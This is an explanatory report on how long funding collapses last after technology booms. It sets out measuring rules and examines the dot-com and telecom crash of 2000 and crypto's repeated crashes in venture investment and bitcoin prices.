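# How long funding collapses last after technology booms, and what sets their length

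## What counts as a funding collapse and how its length is measured

New technologies often attract money quickly. Investors and governments pay for years of work because of what a field might become, and when results disappoint or credit tightens, many of them stop paying at about the same time. The slump that follows is a funding collapse, which artificial intelligence researchers call a "winter" in their own field. Funding has returned to some fields within about two years, while others have waited decades.

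The usual estimates of how long a slump lasts conflict, mostly because they measure different periods. In the dot-com crash, for example, the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index heavy in technology companies, fell 77%, from a peak of 5,132 on 10 March 2000 to a close of 1,185 on 23 September 2002. Measured to that low point, the crash lasted two and a half years. But after inflation the index did not regain its peak until January 2018, almost eighteen years after the crash began, according to Goldfarb and Kirsch's history of technology booms, *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019).

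### The measuring rules

From here on, "funding collapse" means a fall of at least a third in a field's yearly funding after a boom. The sums are in constant dollars, which are adjusted for inflation so that different years can be compared. The one-third threshold is a convention that excludes ordinary dips, such as a fall of a fifth.

The peak is the year of highest funding before the fall, and the trough is the year of lowest funding after it. The time to trough is the number of years between them. Full recovery comes in the first year when funding, in constant dollars, returns to its earlier peak, and a collapse lasts from the peak to full recovery. A revival that fades before funding reaches the old peak does not end the collapse. If funding has still not returned to that peak, the case is unfinished, and only a minimum length is known.

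A collapse could also be timed by measures other than yearly funding, which change at different speeds. Share prices tend to move first, because they reflect investors' expectations of all future profits and can change in an afternoon. Venture capital (money invested in young private companies in return for a share of them) usually reacts more slowly, because funds raise money before they spend it. Legislatures set public budgets once a year, and grants already awarded keep laboratories running for a while after a cut. Papers lag further still, because students who joined in the boom publish during the bust. Headcount can fall quickly or slowly, since a start-up can dismiss its staff within weeks while a university department keeps its professors until they retire.

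Share prices can also mislead because a company may move into a different business before its price recovers. A share in the Radio Corporation of America cost $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. Adjusted for dividends, the price did not return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, and by then, Goldfarb and Kirsch note, RCA was making most of its money from television. Thirty years is therefore an accurate measure of how long RCA's shareholders waited to recover their losses, but a poor measure of how long the collapse in radio lasted.

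Publication counts are difficult to use because it is hard to decide which papers belong to a field. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, collected sixteen published illustrations of AI's history and put them on one scale, from −10 for the deepest winter to +10 for the peak of summer. The illustrations show 1995 to 2010 as a winter. Yet research boomed between 2000 and 2010 on the Semantic Web, an effort to make web pages readable by machines so that programs could reason about them. The standard classification of computing research places that work under information systems, so a count of papers labelled "artificial intelligence" would miss much of it. Sources also date the winter differently. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, has it running through the 1990s and early 2000s. None of these dates are based on a budget series.

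Whether a technology has a funding collapse to measure also depends on the country. Electric lighting had a bust in Britain but none in Ohio. Charles Brush lit a square in Cleveland with electric arc lamps in 1879, and a small circle of local businessmen financed his company and mostly held on to their shares. In London, where the stock exchange was open to small traders who could buy on two weeks' credit, the same lighting system became part of a speculative bubble. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882, and in mid-May the British Brush company lost £600,000 of its market value in three days. Goldfarb and Kirsch use the two cases to show that access to a market can determine whether a boom forms.

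The main measure here is the money going into the field each year from whichever source paid for most of the work. Prices, papers and headcount are supporting evidence.

### One invented series, four answers

Even with a single agreed series, the stopping rule makes a large difference. Suppose a field's funding peaks at $100 million in year 0 and prices in the wider economy rise by 3% a year. The figures are invented, in millions of dollars:

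| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current dollars | 100 | 60 | 45 | 55 | 82 | 88 | 101 | 110 | 120 | 132 |
| Constant (year 0) dollars | 100 | 58 | 42 | 50 | 73 | 76 | 85 | 89 | 95 | 101 |

The fall is 58% in constant dollars, well past the one-third line. Here is how long it lasts under four rules:

- **Trough only:** two years. Funding stops falling in year 2.
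- **Half recovered:** four years. The field lost $58 million and has to regain $29 million of it, which takes it to $71 million. It passes that in year 4.
- **Fully recovered in current dollars:** six years.
- **Fully recovered in constant dollars:** nine years.

The longest answer is four and a half times the shortest. The last two answers differ by three years only because of inflation, since $101 million in year 6 buys what $85 million bought at the peak. If inflation were 6% instead of 3%, the year 9 figure would be worth only $78 million in peak-year money, and the collapse would still not be over. The answer for "half recovered" would be three years if the term meant half of the old peak instead of half of the loss.

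Measuring a collapse until funding fully recovers in constant dollars avoids having to decide what a sensible level of funding would have been. But this rule may be too strict, because the peak was a boom year, when funding may have been unwisely high, and a field can do good work on 85% of that amount. The time to trough should therefore be reported alongside the full length.

The length of a collapse also doesn't measure how far funding falls. In years 1 to 8, the invented field receives about $231 million less, in constant dollars, than it would have if funding had stayed at its peak. About three quarters of that shortfall occurs by the end of year 4, and a recovery in year 9 comes too late for a laboratory that runs out of cash in year 3.

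### The hype cycle as evidence

Many people in technology judge whether funding will return by using the hype cycle, a chart that the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. The curve starts at a "technology trigger", climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment", then rises along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity".

*Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, by Gartner analysts Linden and Fenn (2003), explains the reasoning behind the hype cycle. Publicity drives the curve's first rise, when prototypes may be the only products available. The first products then disappoint publicly, press coverage turns negative, and weaker suppliers merge or fail. The remaining suppliers improve their products with help from a few early customers, which leads to a second rise, based on performance and real use. The plateau begins when roughly 30%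 of the intended users have adopted the technology.

The hype cycle curve is nearly useless for measuring how long a trough lasts. Linden and Fenn allow two to four years for "fast-track" technologies (which skip the peak and the trough), five to eight for normal ones, and one or two decades for slow ones. The Gartner analyst Mark Raskino gives ten to thirty years in The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. All of these spans cover the whole journey to mainstream use, and the trough is only part of that.

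A fall on the curve also doesn't show that funding has collapsed, because the curve doesn't measure money. Its vertical axis was "visibility" in 2003 and Gartner now labels it expectations. Analysts agree among themselves where to put each technology. In August 2024 Gartner (2024) put generative AI past its peak, on the grounds that business interest was moving from excitement about the models to uses that earn a return. That same month The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) reported that big technology firms had spent tens of billions of dollars on AI models and were promising to spend much more.

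The chart could still give a probability that a technology in the trough will recover. Linden and Fenn argued that most technologies follow the curve because human attitudes stay the same from one technology to the next. But they also described "phoenix" technologies, including AI, that keep cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment, "ghosts" that work but that few people want, and others that become extinct before the plateau. With these exceptions, it is hard to think of a history that would contradict the model.

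Outsiders who checked Gartner's hype cycle charts were unimpressed. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy and utility technologies through Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009. They compared the chart positions of three of them (tidal power, photovoltaics and a cleaner way of burning coal) with counts of news articles and internet searches. They strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's own technology databases for hype cycles and found "incongruences" in the firm's reports. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany, after finding no existing retrospective, reviewed over two decades of charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and concluded that "an alarming number of technology trends are flashes in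 the pan".

The Economist extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement through a trough of despondency to widespread use. It also found that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not recover. If both shares come from the same list, at least half of the technologies went through a trough, and many of the others either spread without one or never got that far.

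These figures are rough because names on the charts split and merge. Linden and Fenn describe machine learning and regression statistics combining into "data mining" in the 1990s. Six in ten may be too high, since some technologies that seem to have died may have only changed names, and some that disappeared recently may return. The estimate still suggests that troughs don't always end, but it doesn't measure how many years the other four in ten took to recover.

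### How often booms end in busts

Share prices allow for larger and older samples. In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues (2018) statistically tested for bubbles in the share prices of firms behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They detected bubbles in about 73% of cases, according to a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*A study of 175 years of stock market activity*, 2018). Better-known innovations had bigger bubbles.

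The innovating companies' shares beat the market over the whole bubble, and the companies found it easier to raise capital while it lasted, so the 73% is not a failure rate. A statistical test can detect a rise and fall that leaves a company better funded than before.

Goldfarb and Kirsch use a narrower definition. They call any large rise and fall in prices a boom and bust, and reserve the word "bubble" for episodes with an influx of inexperienced investors and an identifiable story that drew them in. They studied 58 innovations from 1850 to 1970, reading old newspapers and sometimes rebuilding share indices by hand, and scored each for "frothiness", their measure of speculative activity. They then tested their explanation on 30 more recent technologies. Radio had a boom and bust, but insulin, polyester and the laser did not. In some cases their theory predicted a bubble that did not occur.

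The two studies found different bubble rates partly because they sampled differently. Sorescu and colleagues tested innovations using the share prices of parent firms. Goldfarb and Kirsch included technologies that investors could not bet on by buying shares in a company devoted to them, and they argue that a bubble cannot form without such a company. Including more of these technologies lowers a sample's bubble rate. A field that depends on public budgets may have no share prices to fall, but it can still lose its funding.

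*Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024* (Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler, 2026), which covers the longest price record, found 394 three-year periods in which the US market rose by at least half. Within five years, another rise of that size had followed 144 of them, and a complete reversal had followed only 50. Recovery was less common after deeper falls. The market made up its losses within five years in 95 of 154 cases after three-year falls of 20% or more, and in 27 of 72 cases after falls of 30% or more. These periods overlap month by month, so a single event such as the crash of October 1929 is counted many times, and Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler warn against computing precise odds from the rarer events.

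There is also evidence on single industries, which are closer to a technology field. Prices stayed flat on average, rather than crashing, after about a hundred industry booms in two samples running from 1871 to 2024. Volatility rose after a boom, which made both large gains and large losses more likely.

### Fields that never came back

A study that includes only technologies whose funding recovered has survivorship bias, and its estimate of how long collapses last will be too short. The standard examples of recovery are Britain's railways and the internet, which people remember because they use them. Far fewer people remember the claims made about carbon nanotubes, or the forecast that every home would have a 3D printer.

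Averaging only the fields that recovered can greatly understate how long collapses last. Suppose ten fields collapse in the same year. Four recover after six years and the other six are still below their peaks after twenty, which matches The Economist's proportions. The average for the four that recovered is six years, but the median for all ten is more than twenty.

The same bias can distort explanations. Goldfarb and Kirsch compare it to studying the diets of champion racehorses. The winners may all have eaten plenty of oats, but the horses that came last may have too. Even if every field that recovered had left useful equipment behind, that would prove little without checking whether the fields that stayed poor had done the same. Goetzmann and colleagues tested their own data for this kind of bias by assuming that when an industry vanished from the record, its investors had moved their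 money into the general market. The results hardly changed. They could not run the same test for whole countries, and they caution that a sample from pre-revolutionary Russia would lead to a different conclusion about recovery than the American sample does.

This report compares dot-com companies, crypto, gene therapy, AI, nanotechnology, fusion and supersonic passenger flight. In some of these seven fields, funding stayed low for a very long time. Private investors provided most of the money for the dot-coms and crypto, while governments provided most of it for fusion's first decades and the early supersonic airliners. AI has relied on both at different times. The booms also differed in what they left behind, from fibre-optic cable to very little.

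The seven fields are hand-picked, not a random sample. Each is included because it had a boom and then a reputation for a slump, so dramatic falls are more likely to be on the list than quiet ones. Each field still has to be checked to see whether funding fell by a third. The list omits cloud computing and solar power, which The Economist counts among the technologies that spread without a bust, so we can use it to see how much the length of a collapse varies, but not how often booms end in one.

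## The dot-com and telecom crash of 2000

The boom of the late 1990s funded two kinds of business. Dot-coms were young companies that sold goods, services or advertising over the web. Telecom companies such as Global Crossing, Level 3 and Qwest built networks to carry the traffic, laying fibre-optic cable (glass strands that transmit data as light) between cities and under the oceans. The dot-coms raised money from venture capital and share sales. The telecom companies also borrowed heavily, which made it harder for them to survive a bad year.

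### How the money stopped

Many dot-com investors believed in a strategy called "Get Big Fast". They thought the first company to win customers in a market would lock out its rivals, so it should spend heavily on advertising and servers and worry about profit later. In 1999 the 200 largest dot-coms together lost $6.2 billion on sales of $21 billion, according to CFA Institute's *Venture Capital* (2024).

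The strategy was hard to disprove while the companies were still trying to get big. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) uses the business press to trace how investors changed their minds. After the Christmas season of 1998, journalists and investors judged online shops by their revenue and customer numbers, and sales beat the widely cited forecast of $2.3 billion. A year later revenue had doubled or trebled, but few of the shops had made a profit, and they no longer had an excuse. Borrowing was also becoming more expensive, as the US Federal Reserve's main interest rate rose from about 4.7% in early 1999 to 6.5% in May 2000 (Smith, 2025, *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop*).

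Share prices began to fall in March 2000, but funding took longer to collapse. In the following two quarters, 27 venture-backed internet companies still went public, and venture firms raised $16.5 billion for new investments. The number of these public offerings fell from 44 in the third quarter of 1999 to none in the last quarter of 2000. New commitments to internet venture funds fell 98%, from $15.1 billion in the last quarter of 1999 to $283 million in the third quarter of 2001.

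Goldfarb and his co-authors built a mathematical model to explain why investors left altogether instead of backing cheaper, more modest internet companies. In the model, venture firms share in profits but not in losses, and the people who supply their money can't tell large gambles from small, sensible projects. After enough failures, these investors assume that the venture firms are still gambling and withdraw, even if the firms have already changed their approach. They return only after seeing some of the smaller projects succeed. As Goldfarb and his co-authors concede, the model probably fits ordinary buyers of new shares better than it fits pension funds and endowments, which know more about what venture firms do. Still, it plausibly explains why a bust can continue after the mistake that caused it has been corrected.

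The telecom companies overestimated how fast internet traffic was growing. WorldCom, one of the largest, claimed that traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow almost 2,000-fold at WorldCom's rate but only eightfold at the true rate, so a network built for WorldCom's forecast would have been about 250 times too big.

Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July. Their suppliers suffered too. Smith reports that revenue at Ciena, which made equipment for sending data through fibre, fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million, and shares in Corning, the largest maker of the fibre, fell from nearly $100 to about $1.

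### Internet use kept growing

Customer demand kept growing after investors pulled out. According to the US Census Bureau, online retail sales rose from about $28 billion in 2000 to about $45 billion in 2002. High-speed connections in the United States nearly tripled over the same two years, from roughly 7 million lines to 20 million, according to the Federal Communications Commission. Internet traffic was doubling every year, which is very fast growth by the standards of almost any other industry, and was disastrous only for companies that had borrowed in the expectation of a twelvefold increase.

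The funding collapse is a poor guide to how the technology was doing or how many companies closed. In an article excerpted by CIO Index, Kirsch, Goldfarb and Timothy Laseter found that most people they asked put the failure rate of dot-coms at around 90%. The real figure was closer to half.

In a 2007 study in the Journal of Financial Economics, Goldfarb and colleagues got that figure from the files of a single venture fund in the north-eastern United States. They took 1,142 of the 2,679 funding requests the fund had received, then removed companies that did not depend on the internet for revenue and those that never launched a product, which left 788. Of these, 48% survived through 2004, meaning the original company or a buyer was still offering the service.

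An average of 14% of the companies closed each year, similar to the 15% rate among American carmakers between 1900 and 1909 and television makers in the early 1950s. Among tyre makers, the rate was 10% a year before the industry's 1921 shakeout and 30% during it. The rate for penicillin producers was much lower, at about 6%.

The 48% survival rate depends on which companies are counted. It includes 57 companies that other firms bought, and without them the rate would be about 41%. Including the 205 internet ventures that never launched would lower it from 48% to about 38%. But the files seem to contain a larger share of weak companies than the industry as a whole, which would make the estimate too low. The separate study of nearly 2,000 online marketplaces for businesses found that 55% were still active two years after September 2002.

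Companies that had received venture capital were no more likely to survive than those that hadn't. Companies that had never raised large sums didn't have to justify spending them, and many small ones apparently carried on without outside money. According to the CFA Institute, the average venture fund started in 1999 lost 4.29% a year, and the average fund started in 2000 lost 2.51% a year.

### When the money came back

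**Share prices.** Based on closing prices, Fox Business' *Milestones for the Nasdaq composite* puts the Nasdaq's peak at 5,048 and its low at 1,114 on 9 October 2002, slightly later than the date given earlier. The index closed above its old record on 23 April 2015, "fifteen years, one month and thirteen days" after the peak, according to AP's *Nasdaq sets record high, 15 years after dot-com bubble* (2015). But it would have needed to reach 6,908 to match the peak after inflation, according to Fox Business' *By the numbers*, so it did not fully recover in real terms until January 2018.

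The makeup of the index had also changed by 2015. Technology companies' share of it fell from 65% in 2000 to 42% in 2015, and their number fell from 1,207 to 443. WorldCom's shareholders never recovered their losses, although investors who held the whole index did in 2018.

**Venture capital.** Here there are two amounts to follow: what venture funds invest in companies, and what they raise from their own backers.

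Venture investment in US companies fell from $99.2 billion in 2000 to $38 billion in 2001 and $18.9 billion in 2003, according to *Venture Impact*, a report on venture-backed companies that uses the accounting firm PwC's survey. It recovered to $30.4 billion in 2007 before the financial crisis pushed it down to $19.5 billion in 2009. Because prices rose by about a sixth between 2003 and 2009, investment in constant dollars was lower in 2009, at 84% below the peak compared with 82% in 2003. Under the rules used here, the trough therefore came nine years after the peak, although the dot-com crash had brought investment nearly as low within three.

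Venture capital investment peaked in 2000 at almost double the $54.9 billion of 1999, according to Fortune's *decoding venture capital industry spin* (2016). PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) and the National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, noted at the time that the $21.2 billion invested in 2002 was close to the 1998 total. A PwC partner described that level as healthy by historical standards. The lean years did not prevent important companies from starting, as Facebook, Airbnb, Dropbox and Uber all date from the decade after the crash.

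The date of full recovery depends on the data source, because data firms count deals differently and have revised the total for 2000. NVCA (2020), using PitchBook data, put investment at more than $130 billion in both 2018 and 2019, above the 2000 peak without adjusting for inflation. According to TechNewsLit (2019), PwC and CB Insights counted $99.5 billion in 2018, less than the $119.6 billion in the same series for 2000.

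Adjusting for inflation makes the recovery date even later. In 2020 prices, the 2000 peak was worth about $158 billion if the original figure was $105 billion, or about $180 billion if it was $119.6 billion. The 2020 total may have exceeded the lower figure but not the higher one. The 2021 total clearly exceeded both. It was $18.8 billion higher than the 2025 total, according to GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments*, and the 2025 total was $320 billion, according to NVCA (2026). Full recovery therefore came in 2021, or in 2020 at the earliest.

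The money that venture funds raised fell faster, dropping 93% from $105.8 billion in 2000 to $7.7 billion in 2002, according to Science and Engineering Indicators' *New capital committed to U.S. venture capital funds* (2006). The number of funds raising money fell from 653 to 108, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Venture Funds See Belt Tightening In 2002*, which uses a slightly different count. In 2021, fundraising also passed its 2000 peak, reaching $170 billion, but by only about 2% after inflation.

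Fundraising reached $222.7 billion in 2022 but fell to $67 billion in 2025, a new collapse under the one-third rule. NVCA considers 2020 to 2022 the abnormal years and suggests that $60 billion to $80 billion a year may be the new normal. Investment in companies held up far better because sovereign wealth funds, corporations and other large investors now often buy stakes directly rather than through venture funds.

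Adjusted for inflation, investment by US telecom network operators has never returned to its 2000 level. The trade association USTelecom puts it at about $118 billion that year, and it had fallen by roughly half by 2003. In 2022 it reached about $102 billion, the most in two decades, but the 2000 total was equivalent to about $200 billion in 2022 dollars. Part of the reason is that equipment became much cheaper for the capacity it provides. Operators could carry far more traffic on a smaller budget, so lower spending doesn't mean that the networks were underfunded.

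According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, employment at companies that design computer systems for other businesses fell from about 1.3 million in 2001 to 1.1 million in 2003, then passed its 2001 level in 2007. People who could write software therefore had a fairly short wait for jobs to return. Telecom companies employed about 1.4 million people in 2001 and roughly half that by the early 2020s, and many of the people who had built and run the networks had to find other work.

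**Computer science enrolment.** Students quickly turned away from computer science after the crash. The number of new majors halved between autumn 2000 and autumn 2007 at North American universities that award doctorates in computing, according to surveys by the Computing Research Association. Bachelor's degrees in computing kept rising until 2004 because students who had enrolled during the boom were still finishing. Degrees then fell from about 59,500 to 38,000 in 2009 and returned to their earlier level in 2015, according to the US Department of Education.

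The number of graduates was therefore still falling two years after software employment recovered. A teenager choosing a degree in 2003 would have seen headlines about layoffs but graduated into a good job market in 2007.

### The unused fibre

Telecom companies laid more than 80 million miles of fibre across the United States during the boom, according to Smith. That is enough to cross the country more than 25,000 times, so the figure must count every strand in a cable separately. Digging the trench is expensive but adding strands is cheap, so companies put in many more strands than they needed.

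A strand of fibre carries no data until someone "lights" it by installing lasers and receivers at its ends. Four years after the crash, 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still dark, partly because companies had overbuilt and partly because engineers had learned to send many colours of light through one strand at once, each carrying its own data. Networks could therefore add capacity by upgrading strands already in use. This means the cables were used more than the share of dark fibre suggests, and much of the fibre might have stayed dark even if WorldCom's forecast had been more accurate.

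Excess capacity pushed prices down. William Norton, a co-founder of the data-centre company Equinix, surveyed what US network operators paid for wholesale internet access. The monthly price of one megabit per second was about $1,200 in 1998, $675 in 2000, $120 in 2003 and $5 in 2010. It fell by about 25% a year in the two years before the crash and by about 44% a year in the three years after it, which suggests that the glut sped up a decline that technology had begun.

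New owners then bought the networks out of bankruptcy for a fraction of what they had cost. Global Crossing listed assets of $22.4 billion when it filed for bankruptcy. In December 2003 Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-owned investor, bought 61.5% of the reorganised company for $250 million, which valued the whole company at about $400 million. The Indian telecom group VSNL agreed in 2004 to buy an undersea network from the conglomerate Tyco for $130 million. Tyco had spent more than $2 billion on it. WorldCom came out of bankruptcy as MCI, and Verizon bought it in 2006.

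The new owners could make money at low prices because they didn't have to repay the original debts. Level 3, which had avoided bankruptcy, bought several of its former rivals, including Global Crossing in 2011. By then Level 3 was carrying films for Netflix, which had started streaming in 2007. YouTube, founded in 2005, also depended on moving large amounts of video cheaply.

### Did cheap fibre bring the money back?

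The excess fibre laid during the boom may have made later internet services possible, and the case is strongest for video. At 1998 prices, sending films to millions of homes would have cost far more than subscribers would pay. Someone would probably have built the capacity eventually, but lenders who had just lost billions on fibre would have been slow to finance it.

Cheap fibre is a poor explanation for when funding returned, though. Wholesale prices fell by more than 80% between 2000 and 2003, while venture investment fell by about the same proportion. By 2010 bandwidth cost less than 1% of its 2000 price, yet venture investment was below a fifth of its peak in constant dollars. If investors had been waiting for cheap capacity, they should have come back at least a decade earlier.

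Long-distance fibre also did not reach people's homes. Homes got faster connections mainly over television cables and telephone lines, which cable and local phone companies upgraded using income from existing subscribers. By the end of 2004 the United States had about 38 million high-speed lines, more than five times as many as in 2000. Online video services such as YouTube needed both these home connections and cheap long-distance fibre.

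Search advertising needed little bandwidth, since a page of text results is small enough for a dial-up modem. Google became profitable in 2001, when most of the new fibre was unused, and its revenue grew from under $100 million that year to about $3.2 billion in 2004, when it went public. Its growth gave investors the kind of evidence the crash had destroyed, that an internet company could make a lot of money. Ten venture-backed internet companies went public in the last quarter of 2004, the most since the third quarter of 2000. That revival fits Goldfarb and colleagues' model, in which visible successes bring investors back, though total venture funding barely moved.

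Interest rates explain the later recovery better than the early years of the slump. The Federal Reserve cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1% between 2001 and 2003, but venture investment stayed near its low. Rates were close to zero again for several years after 2008, and annual investment roughly trebled between 2009 and 2015 but remained far below the peak. Funds did not pass the old record until 2020 to 2022, when they raised $485 billion in three years, with rates near zero for most of the period. NVCA attributes that surge to low rates, and the fall in fundraising after rates rose supports its view. Low rates alone were evidently not enough in 2003, when investors had recent losses and few successes to look at.

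The most likely explanation for the recovery is that profitable companies reopened the market for internet shares in about 2004, broadband and cheap fibre made new kinds of business possible over the following years, and very low interest rates lifted funding above the peak that the boom had produced.

### The intervals

Venture investment is the main measure for the dot-coms because it funded most of these young companies. Its collapse lasted 21 years. The collapse in telecom investment had not ended by 2022, so only its minimum length is known. All sums and share prices are in constant dollars.

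| Measure | Peak | Trough | Full recovery | Time to trough | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture investment in companies | 2000 | 2009 (first low in 2003) | 2021 | 9 years (3 to the first low) | 21 years |
| Money raised by venture funds | 2000 | 2002 | 2021 | 2 years | 21 years |
| Telecom investment | 2000 | 2003 or later | Unfinished | At least 3 years | More than 22 years |
| Nasdaq Composite | March 2000 | October 2002 | January 2018 | 2.6 years | Almost 18 years |
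| Computer systems design jobs | 2001 | 2003 | 2007 | 2 years | 6 years |
| Computing degrees | 2004 | 2009 | 2015 | 5 years | 11 years |

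## Crypto's repeated crashes

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people can own and trade without a bank. A network of computers keeps a shared record, called a blockchain, of who owns what. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, launched in 2009. Thousands of others followed, along with companies that trade them, store them or build software on them.

Crypto has crashed four times since 2013. Its reputation for bouncing back rests on the price of bitcoin, which took about three years to recover from each of the first three crashes. Venture funding recovered about as quickly after 2018 but has not recovered from the collapse that began in 2022.

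### Four crashes in the price of bitcoin

The first crash deepened in February 2014, when Mt. Gox, then the largest bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt. The second ended the 2017 craze for new tokens. The third began in November 2021 and got worse the next year when the exchange FTX failed, whose founders had been funding AI safety research.

*How Long Did Bitcoin Take to Recover* (Daodu, 2026) compared daily closing prices since 2013. Bitcoin lost more than three quarters of its value in each of the first three crashes. The last column gives the pre-crash peak adjusted for US consumer prices, which is the price bitcoin had to reach for a full recovery.

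| Crash | Peak | Low | Fall | Old peak after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,127 | $172 | 85% | About $1,180 (February 2017) |
| Second | $19,665 | $3,216 | 84% | About $20,800 (December 2020) |
| Third | $67,539 | $15,794 | 77% | About $76,700 (November 2024) |
| Fourth | $124,740 | $40,876 so far | 67% so far | Not yet reached |

After adjusting for inflation, bitcoin's three recoveries took about equally long, at 3.2, 3.0 and 3.0 years. In current dollars, the third was the fastest, taking 847 days against 1,131 and 1,097 for the first two. It also followed the smallest fall, but Daodu warns that three cases can't prove that recoveries from smaller crashes are faster. The third recovery took longer in constant dollars because consumer prices rose by about an eighth between the 2021 peak and March 2024, when bitcoin passed its old record in current dollars. Bitcoin didn't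 make up that eighth until November.

The fourth crash began in October 2025 and was still going in early December 2026. By November, it had outlasted the 410-day slide of 2013 to 2015 (Daodu, 2026, *Bitcoin's 411-Day Decline Is Its Longest Ever*). In early December, people who sold bitcoin for less than they had paid lost $5 billion in a single day, according to *Bitcoin Realized Losses Hit $5 Billion in a Single Day* (Belov, 2026).

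Bitcoin's price fell to $40,876 on 5 December, its lowest in almost three years. CFi.CN's *AI恐惧难消比特币熊市创最长纪录* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, attributes that week's selling mainly to fears about AI. Several AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some encryption standards. Officials saw no immediate threat, but holders worried about the cryptography that protects their coins.

Bitcoin would have to triple from that low to regain its peak. Earlier recoveries took 469 to 732 days from the low, so CFi.CN expects a full recovery in 2028 at the earliest, a forecast that assumes the price has stopped falling.

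### Venture funding stopped following the price

The first crash didn't cause a funding collapse. Industry tallies from the time put venture investment in bitcoin companies at under $100 million in 2013, roughly $350 million in 2014 and nearly $500 million in 2015. The field was so small that money from a few new investors could offset the effect of lost confidence.

The second crash hit funding harder than the first. Much of the money in 2017 and 2018 came from initial coin offerings, in which projects sold new tokens to the public, often before they had written the software. These sales raised billions of dollars in each of those years but had almost stopped by 2019. Venture investment fell less, from roughly $4 billion in 2018 to about $3 billion in each of the next two years, according to the data firm CB Insights. That drop may be smaller than one-third. CB Insights counted about $25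 billion in 2021, more than most estimates of 2018's venture money and coin offerings combined.

Venture investment then reached roughly $30 billion a year in 2021 and 2022. It fell from $8 billion in the second quarter of 2022 to $2.3 billion in the same quarter of 2023, according to Cryptonews' *Crypto Investment Declines for Fifth Consecutive Quarter, Fails to Find Bottom*. That was less than the $3.1 billion quarterly average for the seven years to 2022, according to Blockworks' *Funding Wrap*. Both sites took their numbers from Galaxy, a financial company that holds bitcoin and publishes the most widely used count.

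Bitcoin's price more than doubled in 2023, but crypto venture investment was less than $10 billion. By July 2024, Galaxy's analysts had concluded that venture investment no longer tracked bitcoin's price, CoinDesk (2024) reported. Investment in 2024 was only about $11.5 billion. In the second quarter of 2025 it was $1.97 billion, one of the lowest quarterly totals since 2020 in Galaxy's data, although bitcoin was trading above its 2021 record.

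The 2025 total was much higher, at $20 billion, according to Galaxy's *Crypto and Blockchain Venture Capital*. That was still only a little over half the 2021 peak, which was worth about $36 billion in 2025 prices. A quarter of the $20 billion also went to two established companies rather than to young ones trying out new uses for a blockchain. Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, accounted for $2 billion, and Revolut, a British banking app that also offers crypto, accounted for $3 billion.

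Then the price crashed again, and venture investment mostly held up. Companies raised $14.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Crypto Venture Investment Fell 20% to $4.5 Billion in the Third Quarter* (2026). At that pace, the total for the year would be about $19 billion, close to that of 2025. The worst of the price fall came after September, so its full effect may not be visible yet. Still, venture investment now seems only weakly linked to the price, whether the price rises or falls.

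The money venture funds raise for future investments is a worse sign. Only three new crypto funds finished raising money in the third quarter of 2026, the fewest since 2019.

Galaxy (2026) gives several reasons why backers have stayed away. Some lost money in 2022 and 2023, and others now prefer AI. Large investors can also buy exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that hold bitcoin directly and trade on the stock market. In 2017, a pension fund that expected bitcoin to rise had few convenient ways to invest in it, one of which was a crypto venture fund. Since January 2024, it has been able to buy a US bitcoin ETF in minutes, and none of that money goes to start-ups.

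### How a rising price can pay for the work

In most fields, a funding collapse ends only when someone decides to fund the work again. In crypto, it can also end without that decision, because many projects hold large reserves of their own tokens.

Suppose a project owns 50 million tokens and spends $5 million a year on developers. At $2 a token, its reserve would pay for 20 years of work. If the price falls by 90%, the reserve covers only two years. If the price returns to $2, the reserve covers 20 years again, even if the project hasn't finished a product or persuaded an investor. In practice, selling that many tokens would push the price down, so the reserve would pay for less work than this, but the amount would still rise and fall with the token price.

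A higher price also makes early holders rich, and some of them invest in new companies. Venture funds can sell their tokens and return the profits to their backers, who may then put money into the next fund. Assets at the crypto arm of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz fell by almost 40% between 2024 and 2025, to $9.5 billion, partly because it had started making such payouts, according to Fortune (2026).

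This also fits the dot-com model, in which investors stay away until they see successes. A dot-com had to show a profit, which took years, but many crypto buyers count a rising price as success, and they can see it immediately. They don't need to wait for a product launch or regulatory approval, because bitcoin already does what its designer built it to do.

Mining equipment also keeps running after a crash. Bitcoin miners operate specialised computers that race to add the next batch of transactions to the record, and the winner earns new coins. The software adjusts the difficulty about every two weeks to keep batches arriving roughly every ten minutes, however many machines are competing. When a price fall drives some miners out, the race gets easier and those who remain earn more coins for the same electricity. Their machines are useless for almost anything else, so the owners have good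 reason to keep running them as long as the coins cover the power bill.

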